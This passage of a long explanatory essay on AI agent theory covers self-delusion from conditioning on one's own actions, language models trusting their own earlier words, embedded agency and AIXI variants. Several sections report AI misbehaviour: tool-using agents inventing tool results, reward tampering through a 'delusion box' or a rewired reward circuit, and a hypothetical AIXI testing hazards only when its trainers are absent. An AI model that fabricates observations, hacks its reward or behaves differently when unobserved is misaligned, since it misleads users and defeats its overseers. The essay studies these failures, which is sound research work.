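Once the box is open, the model can also learn from what it finds. The two ways of updating then look like this, where $\propto$ means that the results for the two boxes still have to be scaled to add up to 1:

| Conditioning on the pick | Intervening |
|---|---|
| $P(\theta\mid a,o)\propto P(o\mid\theta,a)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(\theta)$ | $P(\theta\mid do(a),o)\propto P(o\mid\theta,a)\,P(\theta)$ |

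The term $P(a\mid\theta)$ drops out. It is the probability that someone who knew where the prize was would open box $a$, so it belongs in the calculation only if the person who chose the box did know. The term $P(o\mid\theta,a)$ stays because the contents of the box are evidence of where the prize is, no matter who opened it.

Suppose box 1 turns out to contain the frog. Intervening correctly gives box 2 a probability of 1. Conditioning gives 0 for both boxes, because conditioning on the pick had already ruled out box 2 and finding the frog rules out box 1. Two zeros can't be normalized into probabilities.

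The correct calculation depends on what causes what. If someone put the prize into whichever box the player had picked, the model's certainty would be justified. The recordings would look the same in that game, so the model cannot learn from them alone which rule to use.

This failure differs from using a delusion box. Here, the model predicts a prize every time, but the agent receives one only half the time, so the prediction is false and the agent gains nothing from it. An agent that uses a delusion box to set its own reward to 1 correctly predicts that it will receive 1.

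### Repeated choices

The delusion can also reinforce itself. Ortega and colleagues simulated an expert playing a machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75 per cent of the time and each of the others 25 per cent. The expert pulls the best arm 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. An imitator that doesn't know which arm is best starts by giving each a 20 per cent chance of being the best.

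Suppose the imitator pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. Conditioning on the pull raises the probability that arm 3 is best from 20 to 60 per cent, and the failure then lowers it to 33 per cent, so the imitator is more confident in arm 3 than it was before the pull. If it instead treats the pull as an intervention, the failure lowers the probability from 20 to about 8 per cent.

Each pull of arm 3 multiplies its odds relative to any other arm by 6, and each failure divides them by only 3, so its odds rise even if it never wins. In one simulated run, the conditioning imitator pulled arm 3 on 19 of 20 steps and won 5 times, although arm 1 was the best. Another run settled on arm 2, and a third happened to settle on arm 1. In all three runs with interventions, the imitator tried several arms and ended up pulling arm 1 almost every time.

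The harm the delusion does depends on where the evidence comes from. Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, describe a self-driving car trained on drivers who had heard the weather forecast and slowed down for ice. The car has no forecast, so it may take its own high speed as evidence that the road is free of ice. They expect the delusion to be large when the expert's actions reveal a lot about the hidden variable (here, whether the road is icy) and the world's responses reveal little. If the car can detect its wheels slipping, it will soon correct its mistake.

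### When the error disappears and when it returns

If a label on each box shows what is inside, the model observes $\theta$ before it picks, so its pick adds no information about $\theta$. Conditioning on the action and intervening on it then give the same prediction, $P(o\mid\theta,a)=P(o\mid\theta,do(a))$. An observation that reveals the hidden variable indirectly, such as a sharp camera image of the floor under the brush, has the same effect.

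Ordinary reinforcement learning avoids the error even when the variable is hidden, because its model of the world assigns no probability to the agent's actions. Each action only selects which distribution of observations applies, so $P(a\mid\theta)$ never enters the calculation. AIXI's formula does this by making actions inputs to each candidate program. Joint AIXI, a variant that predicts its own actions along with everything else, lacks this protection. Ortega and colleagues compare this distinction between actions and observations to the efference copy, which lets a nervous system distinguish its own movements from outside events.

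Acting on a desired return can bring the error back. A Decision Transformer learns from recordings to predict the next action from the situation and the episode's eventual return. A designer then asks for a high return, and the agent takes whatever action the model predicts. Because the designer chose that return, conditioning on it can give false information about the hidden variable. For example, if the recordings come from someone who opened boxes at random, a pick alone reveals nothing about where the prize is. But a model that is conditioned on getting the prize and then picks box 1 must infer that the prize is in box 1.

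Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, measured the cost in a gambling game. A safe action always pays 1. One of the gambles pays 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. In recordings of random play, that gamble accounts for a third of the episodes that returned exactly 1. An agent that asks for a return of 1 therefore gambles a third of the time and averages

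$$\tfrac13\times(-2.5)+\tfrac23\times 1\approx-0.17$$

More data would not help, because the agent copies the lucky gamblers and ignores the unlucky ones. Paster and colleagues instead grouped episodes so that the groups carried no information about luck, and asked the agent for a high average return within a group. The agent then earned the full 1.0 in the game.

Conditioning on success is less harmful when success is exactly what the designer wants. It then makes each action more likely in proportion to how often that action succeeded. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) shows that this cautiously improves on the recorded behaviour, and attributes failures like the gambling example to a mismatch between the success criterion and the real objective.

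### Teaching a model the difference

Ortega and colleagues propose a training method that gives the model two kinds of error signal:

1. Draw a hidden $\theta$ and show it to the expert but not to the model.
2. Have the model predict the expert's action, then sample an action of its own from that prediction.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done, and penalise the model by $-\log P(\bar a)$, where $\bar a$ is the expert's answer. This is the counterfactual signal, because nobody carries out $\bar a$.
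4. Carry out the model's own action and record it in the history.
5. Penalise the model's prediction of the resulting observation $o$ by $-\log P(o)$. This is the factual signal.

In the box game, the model picks at random and finds a frog in half of the rounds, so it learns from the factual signal to predict a frog with probability one half. If the prize stays in the same place for a second round, the model learns from the expert's answers to repeat a pick that found the prize and to switch after a frog. Ortega and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible model trained this way learns to treat its past actions as interventions.

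The method needs an expert who is present during training and knows the hidden variable. With recordings alone, training stalls when the model picks a box that the recorded expert did not, because the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Switching to a recording that starts with the model's pick doesn't help, because the prize was probably in a different box in that recording. Ortega and colleagues left learning from recordings alone as an open problem. Vuorio and colleagues later showed that recordings can be enough in theory, under strong assumptions such as infinitely long demonstrations in which every situation keeps recurring. Their practical method also lets the imitator explore.

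Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, argue that retraining a model on the results of its own actions also removes the delusion. Their example is a model that imitates a stock trader without the trader's private information. It expects a profit whether it buys or sells, because the trader always made one. Its own trades lose money half the time, so after retraining on them it no longer expects every trade to make a profit.

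They also describe a related error in which the hidden variable is the player's skill. In a game of three moves, a player who chooses diamonds every time always wins, a player who opens with a heart wins half the time, and everyone else loses. A model trained on random players learns that only a third of winners opened with a diamond, because most players who opened that way chose something else later and lost. When asked to win, the model opens with a diamond only a third of the time, even though it would then choose diamonds for the remaining moves and win. Successive rounds of retraining on its own winning games raise the share of diamond openings to a half, then two thirds, then 80 per cent.

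### Language models that build on their own mistakes

A language model's actions are the words it writes. People who name a paper's author usually know who wrote it, so in ordinary text the name is good evidence of authorship. In an example from Douglas and colleagues, a model guesses that the author is "Maxwell", then treats its own guess as though an informed person had written it and continues as if it were true.

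Current assistants have had further training on their own outputs, which should reduce this error, and special markers separate their turns from the user's. Experiments still find many failures that resemble this error, but most use models well behind today's best, and few can distinguish a delusion from simple copying.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had models keep a running total of numbers over many turns. They replaced some of each model's earlier answers with wrong ones. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, and this affected larger models too. One explanation is that the models were predicting what a careless writer would put next. Qwen3 models that reason before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had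 trained these models to get the task right, or that they worked out each turn afresh.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, compared how well models correct the same error when it appears in the user's message and when it appears in their own reply. Across 14 models without special reasoning training, accuracy was on average 64.5 per cent lower, in relative terms, when the error was in the model's reply. Tsui attributes this to training examples in which assistants almost never make a mistake and then correct it. That fits the box game quite well, because if the assistant in the examples is always right, its statements are as informative as the expert's picks. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed 89 per cent of the gap, so the models often had the knowledge to correct the error.

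The effect is smaller for errors that the models made themselves. When Tsui moved these errors into the user's message, the models caught only 4 to 11 per cent of them. They may not have known the right answer to many of the rest.

An experiment in *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) comes closer to a false observation. The experimenters inserted a sentence into an agent's reasoning to the effect that it had looked at the grid again and found a different move to be correct. The agent had not looked again. It switched to the suggested move in every case where it had given its original choice a probability below 70 per cent, and in 62.5 per cent of cases where that probability was at least 95 per cent. Neutral sentences did not have this effect. But the experimenters wrote the inserted sentence, so the agent's mistake was to trust words that were not its own, which is not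 quite the same as learning from its own random pick.

An agent can repeat an action without believing it will work. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that small agents become more likely to repeat a tool call after it fails, much like the imitator with its losing arm. The effect depended mainly on whether the wording of the failed call was in view, and hardly on what the error message said. Repetition was about twice as likely when the error message quoted the call as when it didn't. This looks more like copying than a false belief that the call will work.

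### Invented observations

A deluded agent acts as though it had seen something it never saw. Agents that use software tools sometimes even write the missing observation themselves. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested 13 mostly older models with simulated tools such as calendars and weather services. Depending on the model, agents reported tool results without running any tool in 0 to 42.5 per cent of trials.

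The main cause was that the program running the agents let a model write a tool call and a final answer in one go, then accepted the answer without running the call. The model had written "check the weather in London" and continued with a plausible temperature, as a text predictor would. Stopping the model after each call would prevent this particular error.

Agents also invent values when a tool call runs but returns nothing usable. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that instructions prevent this if they give the model an alternative to answering. The cause may therefore be pressure to answer rather than a mistaken inference from the call. If a grader accepts the invented value, the agent is rewarded for it, and training could turn the habit into reward hacking.

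### Recognising their own words

To treat its own words as interventions, a model must first distinguish them from others' words. Models do this poorly when asked directly. *Style, Not Self* (2026) tested whether models could tell if they had written a piece of code, and their adjusted accuracy was between 49 and 58 per cent, close to chance. When models had to choose between two programs, most tended to identify the longer one as their own.

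Language models' predictions show more recognition of their own text than their answers do. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) measured entropy, which is how widely a model spreads probability across possible next words. Each of five trained assistants had lower entropy when reading its own text than when reading any other model's. The gap was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. It was also essentially absent in models that had been trained only to predict text and not yet as assistants.

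This recognition doesn't by itself prevent delusions. Lower entropy means a model is more confident after reading its own words, but the imitator that kept pulling arm 3 was confident too. To avoid the error, the model would also have to stop treating those words as evidence about facts it hasn't checked.

Some models can detect when someone else has inserted words into their responses, apparently by comparing the words with what they had intended to say. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study by the AI company Anthropic, Lindsey (2026) forced Claude models to answer a question with an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked about it afterwards, the models usually called it an accident. But when Lindsey also inserted the internal pattern for "bread" into the model's processing of the text before the answer, the model often accepted the word as intended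 and made up a reason for it. Inserting an unrelated concept, or inserting "bread" only after the answer, did not have the same effect. The result was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and Lindsey describes these abilities as highly unreliable.

Models almost never report interference unless they are prompted to look for it. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) replaced every "the" with an unrelated word while 19 open models were writing their answers. All 19 became less certain of their next words after a replacement, but they reported a switched word in fewer than 0.1 per cent of replies. More often, a model that noticed the odd word blamed the user, a typing error or a joke of its own. After one swap put "Rowboat" into an answer about the days of the week, the model apologised for its mistake and explained what it had meant to say.

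## Agents that include themselves in their model of the world

AIXI never treats its own actions as evidence, because its formula supplies them to the candidate programs as external inputs. For the same reason, it cannot represent the machine that chooses those actions. Several theories try to remove this limitation by including the agent in its own hypotheses. If agents used the delusion box because they knew too little about themselves, agents built on these theories should not use it.

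### What AIXI cannot represent

AIXI can represent a delusion box. A candidate program can simulate the office, produce the camera image, and replace that image with a picture whenever AIXI sends a certain action. Like any other candidate, this program maps actions to percepts, so AIXI can give it a weight, test it and plan with it.

Damage to AIXI's own computation is harder for it to model. When AIXI plans, it assumes that it will choose the best action at every later step, as the maxima in its formula specify. The candidate programs determine only what AIXI will perceive, so none of them can represent damage that makes it choose a worse action.

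Suppose the cleaning robot runs AIXI and has 100 steps left. It can reach a dirty room in 10 steps by the corridor, or in 5 steps by a shortcut past a strong magnet. The magnet would wreck the robot's planner but leave its wheels, brush and camera intact. Once in the room, a healthy robot earns 0.8 per step and a wrecked one earns 0.1. The corridor is worth 90 × 0.8 = 72, and the shortcut is actually worth 95 × 0.1 = 9.5. But AIXI calculates value as if it will keep choosing the best actions, so it values the shortcut at 95 × 0.8 = 76 and takes it.

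The robot might not learn from the accident even if an engineer repaired it. Its history would contain a run of foolish actions, but AIXI takes its past actions as given and learns only from how the world responded to them. It would conclude that foolish actions earn little reward, which it already knew, and would not treat those actions as evidence of damage. The same rule stops it from treating a running brush as evidence of dirt.

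The reference page *Anvil Problem* quotes Yudkowsky's prediction that AIXI will at some point drop an anvil on its own head "just to see what happens". This prediction is stronger than the argument supports. AIXI can represent a world in which every reward after the anvil falls is 0, and if it gives that world enough weight, it will leave the anvil alone. It lacks only the correct explanation, which is that the anvil would destroy the system that chooses its actions.

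In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger (2014) uses a dialogue with a fictional defender of AIXI to argue that it can't reliably learn the right behaviour without the explanation. The defender proposes a scanner that reports the state of AIXI's own transistors. Bensinger replies that AIXI could predict the scanner's output and still assume that changing the transistors wouldn't affect its choices. The defender then proposes that people train AIXI by lowering its reward whenever it approaches something dangerous. Bensinger objects that AIXI would learn what its trainers consider dangerous and ignore any hazard they had overlooked. It might also notice that it is punished only when someone is near the reward button, and test a hazard such as a cliff edge once it was alone.

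Some readers of the post thought this was too pessimistic. One imagined AIXI running on machines that share data across several cities. After losing one machine, this AIXI could learn that when a machine is destroyed, it can no longer observe or control anything in that city, and it could start protecting the others. Another reader remarked that small children also need to be protected from fatal experiments.

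*Anvil Problem* also mentions a possible patch for histories containing actions AIXI would not have chosen. The patched AIXI ignores its record of past actions and works out from its percepts what it would have chosen. If it would have chosen to sweep, and the camera shows its arm flailing, it treats the mismatch as a fact about the environment. After a few harmless encounters with weak magnets, the robot would predict that magnets stop its choices from reaching its motors and take the corridor. It would behave sensibly, although its explanation would still be wrong, since the magnet disrupts the choosing itself.

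### Four features of embedded agents

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe the wider problem with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, sees it only through a screen and acts on it only through a controller. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. They regard AIXI as a good theory of agents like Alexei, and list four features of agents like Emmy:

- They have no well-defined input and output channels. A magnet can affect the robot's planner without passing through its camera.
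- They are smaller than their environment, so they cannot hold a complete and detailed model of it.
- They can reason about themselves and improve themselves.
- They consist of parts similar to the parts of their environment.

These features overlap. An agent can improve itself, for instance, because it consists of parts that it can change.

An agent that reasons about itself also faces a difficulty that AIXI avoids. To compare two actions by conditioning, it needs the probability of each outcome $B$ given each action $A$. If it already knows that it won't take action $A$, then $P(A)=0$, and

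$$P(B\mid A)=\frac{P(B\wedge A)}{P(A)}=\frac{0}{0}$$

Demski and Garrabrant show that an agent that uses logical proofs instead of probabilities can go wrong in a stranger way. The agent can take either a $5 note or a $10 note and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own program and spends a long time searching for proofs about what each choice would bring. It takes the $5 if it finds a proof that doing so brings more money, and otherwise it takes the $10.

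If the agent found a proof of the sentence "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0", it would take the $5. The first half of the sentence would then be true, and so would the second, because logic counts an "if" sentence as true when its condition is false. A proof of the sentence would therefore make the sentence true. Löb's theorem says that whenever one can prove this about a sentence, one can prove the sentence itself. So the agent, given enough time, finds the proof and takes the $5.

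More thinking doesn't help, and neither does experience, because the agent never takes the $10 and finds out what would have happened.

### Letting the environment compute the agent

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, avoid the split between agent and environment. In their earlier model of mortal agents, the environment could rewrite the agent's code, but an infinitely fast computer outside the environment ran it. In the 2012 model, the environment also runs the code, so the agent has only as much computing time and memory as the environment provides.

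Let $\pi_t$ be everything that makes up the agent at step $t$, including its code and memory. The value of a history of such states is

$$V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

Here $\rho$ is the probability that the universe turns the earlier states into $\pi_t$, $u$ is the utility function and $\gamma_t$ is the weight given to step $t$. The formula contains no actions or observations, and it contains no maxima because the only choice comes before the start, when programmers pick the initial program $\pi_1$ with the highest value among those below a certain length.

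This removes the anvil problem. If the magnet would wreck the planner, the sum includes the wrecked planner and everything it does afterward. In the example, a program that drives past the magnet therefore scores 9.5, while one that takes the corridor scores 72.

Orseau and Ring illustrate the idea with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. The agent is a square patch of cells, and part of the patch is its "heart". As with the survival agent, utility is 1 as long as the heart keeps its pattern and 0 afterwards. Small moving patterns can drift in from outside and destroy the heart, so the best initial patch is one that avoids them. The patch may move, spread or merge with its surroundings, so the boundary between agent and environment can disappear after the first step. The agent also doesn't need to contain a representation of the utility function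 $u$.

Because the theory is so general, it gives very little guidance. Orseau and Ring use $\rho$ to stand for the whole universe, and admit that "we greatly lack insight into $\rho$". Hibbard points out that the framework has no method for estimating $\rho$ from what the agent observes. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025), a later formalisation, also has a universal environment simulate the agent. It measures what the agent can do by the length of the shortest program that reproduces the agent's behaviour.

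*New paper* (2014), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an agent that treats its future selves as an ordinary part of the world. This self-reference also causes a problem. In one model based on formal logic, such an agent can put off an important task forever because it always trusts a later self to do it. Orseau and Ring's formula avoids this problem by scoring each program on what happens when the universe runs it, so a program that procrastinates gets a low score. The formula defines which program would be best, but it doesn't give designers a way to write it.

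### Reflective oracles

A less drastic fix keeps AIXI's actions and percepts but enlarges its set of hypotheses. *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) starts from the fact that AIXI considers only computable worlds, which cannot contain an agent as powerful as AIXI because AIXI is uncomputable.

Adding AIXI-like machines to an agent's candidate models of the world leads to a paradox, because a machine could predict its own output and then do the opposite. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about what machines will output, including machines that consult the oracle. According to MIRI's *New papers on reflective oracles and agents*, the oracle avoids the paradox by answering some questions randomly. Suppose a machine queries the oracle about whether it is more likely to output 1 or 0, then outputs the other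 number. The oracle answers at random, so the machine outputs each number half the time. This answer isn't a mistake, because the oracle has to be right only when one output is more likely than the other.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that the resulting set of hypotheses includes worlds that contain the optimal agent itself. This gives the agent a "grain of truth", meaning that it assigns some weight to the world it is in, even when that world contains other agents of equal power. Without this, the usual guarantees that a Bayesian learner's predictions converge to the truth do not apply.

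Wyeth and Hutter view this approach favourably. One reflective oracle is limit-computable, so a program can approach the agent's behaviour given more and more time, a better result than anyone has proved for AIXI. But the agent still has unlimited computing power, and they consider it unclear how the agent would reason about improving itself.

### Agents that predict their own actions

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) introduced Self-AIXI, an agent that learns to predict its own actions from its record of them. AIXI values an action by assuming that it will choose perfectly afterwards, whereas Self-AIXI assumes that it will act as it predicts. Self-AIXI then takes the action with the highest value. Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI.

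In the example with the magnet, Self-AIXI could do better than AIXI at first. If weak magnets had made it choose badly a few times, it could predict more bad choices after the next magnet and assign the shortcut a lower value. But Wyeth and Hutter note that Self-AIXI's beliefs about its policy are independent of its beliefs about its environment. It would therefore learn nothing about itself from watching a magnet wreck an identical robot.

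*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* removes this independence. Its agents have beliefs about whole "universes", each of which includes both the agent and its surroundings. The agent considers universes with shorter descriptions more likely, so it expects similarities between agents. If a robot's software takes 1,000 bits to describe, describing two copies takes only slightly more than 1,000 bits, while describing two unrelated programs of the same length takes 2,000. The agent can then learn about itself from the wrecked robot, and about the other robot from its own choices.

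Including itself in its model of the world changes how an agent plays games against similar agents. Suppose two robots each choose whether to cooperate. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. An agent that treats the other robot's choice as independent of its own does better by refusing, whatever the other does. If the agent instead believes that the other robot will make the same choice as itself with probability $p$, cooperating is worth $3p$ and refusing is worth $p+5(1-p)$, so it cooperates when $p$ is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. The paper proves that agents with a grain of truth eventually settle close to an equilibrium in which each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about itself. It uses reflective oracles to provide the grain of truth.

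This reasoning treats an agent's own action as evidence. It misled the robot with the running brush because the robot assumed that its own choices followed a human operator's habits. An agent with a grain of truth can learn how it makes its own choices. If its brush runs equally often on clean and dirty patches, conditioning on a running brush leaves the probability of dirt unchanged. The agent can still treat its choice as evidence about another robot that actually runs the same software.

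### Joint AIXI

The simplest way to include AIXI in its own hypotheses is to use one probability distribution to predict both its actions and its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call the result joint AIXI. They note that many researchers had assumed it would fail, but that no one seemed to have analysed it in detail.

Both agents begin with a weight $w_i$ for each hypothesis $\nu_i$ and then update it on their history of actions $a$ and percepts $e$. When the agent considers its next action $a_t$, the updated weights are proportional to

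$$\text{AIXI: }\ w_i\,\nu_i(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t})\qquad\qquad \text{joint AIXI: }\ w_i\,\nu_i(a_1e_1\dots a_{t-1}e_{t-1}\,a_t)$$

The double bar in AIXI's notation means that its hypotheses take the actions as given, so a hypothesis gains weight only by predicting percepts. Under joint AIXI, a hypothesis also gains weight by predicting actions, including the one the agent is still considering. Joint AIXI therefore conditions on its actions instead of treating them as interventions.

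Wyeth and Hutter test it in a very simple world. At each step the agent sends a 0 or a 1 and receives the same number as its reward. AIXI learns this rule whatever it sends. If this world has a starting weight of $2^{-20}$, the probability AIXI assigns to the whole sequence of rewards can never fall below $2^{-20}$, so AIXI makes only a limited number of bad predictions. For joint AIXI, some infinite sequences of actions make the corresponding probability fall to 0. On these sequences, joint AIXI never becomes permanently confident that the next reward will match its action, although a person would see the pattern within a few steps.

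The reason is that some of the programs behind the distribution stop producing output, so the probabilities of the possible next symbols can add up to less than 1. The shortfall is the probability that the history ends there. Suppose joint AIXI sends a 1 and assigns probability 0.6 to a reward of 1 and 0.0001 to a reward of 0. The remaining 0.3999 is the probability it assigns to the history ending.

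Normalising the distribution divides each probability by their sum, which removes the shortfall. The probability of a reward of 1 becomes 0.6/0.6001, or about 99.98 per cent. Wyeth and Hutter show that, with this change, joint AIXI learns to predict any deterministic environment that keeps responding, whatever actions it takes. Together, the two results imply that the original version has trouble in the copying world because it keeps predicting that its history may be about to end, not because it expects the wrong reward.

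Wyeth and Hutter also describe a mixture that uses the same joint hypotheses but updates their weights based only on how well they predict percepts. It assigns any sequence of percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that AIXI assigns, so it learns the copying rule even without normalisation. The failure therefore depends on letting actions count as evidence for or against hypotheses.

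An imagined adversary produces the bad sequences by picking each action to make the predictions fail. Wyeth and Hutter consider this worst case because joint AIXI chooses its actions by a process harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so no hypothesis describes its behaviour exactly. They don't know whether joint AIXI would ever produce such a sequence by its own choices. In the copying world, an agent that had learned the rule would send 1 forever, and joint AIXI predicts that sequence well. It is also unknown whether normalisation helps in environments with randomness, though Wyeth and Hutter think this unlikely.

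### Models of the world, of the agent and of both

Joint AIXI's hypotheses cover the agent and the world together, while AIXI's cover only the world. In *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) ask how much such models can differ. An environment model predicts observations for any actions the agent might take. An agent model predicts actions for any observations it might receive. A joint model predicts the actions and observations that will occur when this agent interacts with this environment.

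The models are compared by how many states each one needs. Two histories belong to the same state if they lead to the same predictions about everything the model has to predict.

One example is a world with one hidden bit. Action 0 resets the bit with a fair coin flip, and action 1 leaves it alone. After each action, the agent gets a reading of the bit, which is wrong with a fixed probability, say 10 per cent. If the agent resets the bit and reads a 1, the bit is 1 with probability 90 per cent. If it then leaves the bit alone and reads another 1, the probability rises to 98.8 per cent, and after a third 1 it is 99.9 per cent. The probability never reaches 100 per cent, and each new value slightly changes the prediction for the next reading. An environment model has to allow for an agent that leaves the bit alone any number of times, so it needs infinitely many states.

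The agent in the example follows a simple routine:

1. Reset the bit.
2. Leave it alone once.
3. If the latest reading was 1, leave it alone once more.
4. Start again.

The joint model needs only five states, because this agent never leaves the bit alone more than twice in a row:

| Model | States | What the states record |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Infinitely many | Every probability that the bit is 1 after any series of actions |
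| Agent | 3 | The agent's place in its routine |
| Joint | 5 | The place in the routine and, except before a reset, one of two probabilities that the bit is 1 |

Baltieri and colleagues also define an environment model that covers only the actions this agent might take. Given any other action, it outputs a symbol for "unsupported" and then stays in a sixth state forever. They prove that the joint model always determines this restricted model. It doesn't in general determine the full environment model, because the joint model contains nothing about what would happen if the agent left the bit alone ten times.

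The difference between infinity and five overstates the difficulty of the problem, since a program can track all the environment's states by storing a single probability. The more important problem is that a compact model an agent learns from its own behaviour may describe the coupled system of agent and environment, and not reliably predict the effects of other actions. For example, a cleaning robot that has never covered its camera could learn to predict its ordinary working day almost perfectly, but its model might not soundly predict a day with a picture in front of the lens. Baltieri and colleagues therefore argue that researchers who find a state inside a trained system should ask what that state describes before they interpret it as a belief about the world. They leave the study of trained systems to future work, so how often these systems learn joint models remains an open question.

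### Which theories change the incentive to tamper

The copying world is close to a delusion box, because the agent's action directly sets its reward. AIXI learns the rule and sends 1 forever. Joint AIXI can also learn the rule once its beliefs are normalised, so this repair makes it better at setting its own reward.

Reflective AIXI, Self-AIXI and the agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* are variants of AIXI that differ in what they can believe about themselves and about other agents. Like AIXI, they all choose actions for the reward they expect to receive. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) proves that Self-AIXI performs as well as AIXI under suitable conditions. Under those conditions, Self-AIXI has the same reason as AIXI to use a delusion box if the box offers the most reward. The paper also argues that seeking power follows naturally from maximising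 reward and from curiosity.

Better self-knowledge can still change how an agent judges the risk of tampering. Suppose the cleaning robot gets a reward of 0.8 per step for 100 steps, or could rewire its reward circuit to get 1 per step. Rewiring might also destroy its planner and leave it with no reward. If the probability of this is $x$, the expected reward from rewiring is $100(1-x)$, which exceeds the 80 from cleaning only if $x$ is below 20 per cent. A robot that cannot represent damage to its planner may underestimate $x$ and go ahead. A robot that understands its hardware may refrain, but it may also find a safer way to rewire the circuit, or protect its planner first.

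An agent could postpone tampering if its model covers only its own past behaviour. A robot that has never covered its lens would have no prediction of what happens when it does, so it may never consider doing it. This protection lasts only until the robot explores or learns a fuller model.

Orseau and Ring's space-time embedding is the only one of these theories that doesn't specify the agent's goal. Its utility function can depend on any part of the universe, and one of their examples counts the live cells in the entire grid. An agent with that goal gains nothing by faking a count on a sensor. But the same formula allows a utility function that looks only at the cells where the agent stores its reward, and the best program for that goal would fake the reward. The incentive to fake therefore depends on the utility function, which embedding the agent doesn't determine.

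In the discussion of his post, Bensinger argued that an AI that values things outside itself won't deliberately hack itself, because it won't expect this to make the world better. One reader thought that an agent whose utility function applied to a model of the world could find itself in that model, which would also solve the problem of self-knowledge. Another asked how anyone could build such an agent when it has only its perceptions to work with.

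## Learning where the body ends, and whether having a body helps

An agent can learn from its perceptions alone which of them it causes. Animals do this constantly, and several machine learning methods do a version of it. A cleaning robot with this ability would stop swerving away from its own arm, but it is less clear that it would stop holding a picture in front of its camera. Having a body might seem to help with the second problem, because a robot that ignores the world can run out of power or fall down the stairs.

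### Efference copies

The biologist Erich von Holst pointed out that the same receptors in your skin and joints sense a branch's movement whether you shake the branch or rest your hand on it while the wind moves it. In 1950, two research groups independently explained how an animal distinguishes movements it caused from those it didn't (Fukutomi and Carlson, 2020, *A History of Corollary Discharge*).

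Von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt studied a reflex in flies. When the surroundings move to the right, a fly turns right to keep its view steady. When the fly turns left of its own accord, its surroundings also sweep to the right across its eyes, but the reflex does not pull it back. To test whether the reflex switches off whenever the fly moves, von Holst and Mittelstaedt rotated a fly's head by 180 degrees, which swapped left and right in its view. With the reflex off, the fly should have moved normally, but it circled continuously as soon as it started to move. It moved almost normally in the dark, according to *The Efference Copy Signal as a Key Mechanism for Consciousness*, so the twisted neck alone did not cause the circling.

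Von Holst and Mittelstaedt concluded that the fly subtracts the change it expects from the change it sees. They proposed that the fly's motor centre sends a copy of each command, the efference copy, to the centre that processes vision. Suppose the fly turns 10 degrees to the left, and count movement of the scene to the right as positive:

$$\text{normal head: } 10-10=0 \qquad\qquad \text{rotated head: } -10-10=-20$$

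The fly has no remaining error to correct when its head is the right way up, but when its head is rotated, it reacts as if the world had swung 20 degrees to the left. It then turns left to follow, which makes the error worse.

Roger Sperry rotated one eye of a swellfish and covered the other, and the fish circled too. He then removed different parts of the brain, but the circling stopped only after he removed the part of the optic tectum, a visual centre, that received input from the rotated eye. Sperry's term "corollary discharge" now covers any motor signal that influences sensory processing. An efference copy is one that cancels an expected sensation.

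People have similar signals. *A primer on corollary discharges* (Whitford and Ford, 2026) describes experiments in which people repeat a syllable while researchers record their brain activity. The hearing areas respond less to the person's own voice than to a recording of it, but not if the researchers distort the voice as the person speaks. More than a dozen studies have found a smaller reduction in people with schizophrenia or at high risk of it. This may help explain why some patients attribute their own inner speech to someone else. Such a patient has a false belief about the self, unlike a robot that correctly identifies a picture as a picture.

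Healthy people also make small mistakes of this kind. If you press gently on your eyeball, the world seems to move. It seems to stay still when your eye muscles move the eye, because the brain compensates for movements made by those muscles but not for those caused by your finger.

### Which pixels respond to an action

Psychologists use the term contingency awareness for knowing which events depend on one's own actions. Bellemare, Veness and Bowling (2012), in *Investigating Contingency Awareness Using Atari 2600 Games*, gave it an exact meaning for video games. If $h$ is the history so far, and $o^a_{x,y}(h)$ is the colour of the pixel at $(x,y)$ after the agent takes action $a$, the contingent region is

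$$C(h)=\{(x,y) : o^{a}_{x,y}(h)\neq o^{a'}_{x,y}(h)\ \text{for some actions } a, a'\}$$

In Freeway, a game about a chicken crossing a road, this region contains the chicken but not the cars. In shooting games, it can include the player's bullets, so it does not have to be in one piece.

A game emulator can return to a saved moment, so Bellemare and colleagues could try every action from the same point and compare the results. A robot can't rewind the world, so they also trained a version that predicts whether each pixel will change after each action and marks the pixels where the predictions differ enough between actions. Over 51 games, the average accuracy was 97 per cent with rewinding and 92 per cent without. These figures overstate performance if most of the screen doesn't depend on the action. On average, only 22 per cent of the pixels that the version without rewinding marked really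 depended on the action, and it found 36 per cent of the pixels that did. This was partly because it worked in coarse blocks of pixels. It also needed a different threshold for different games.

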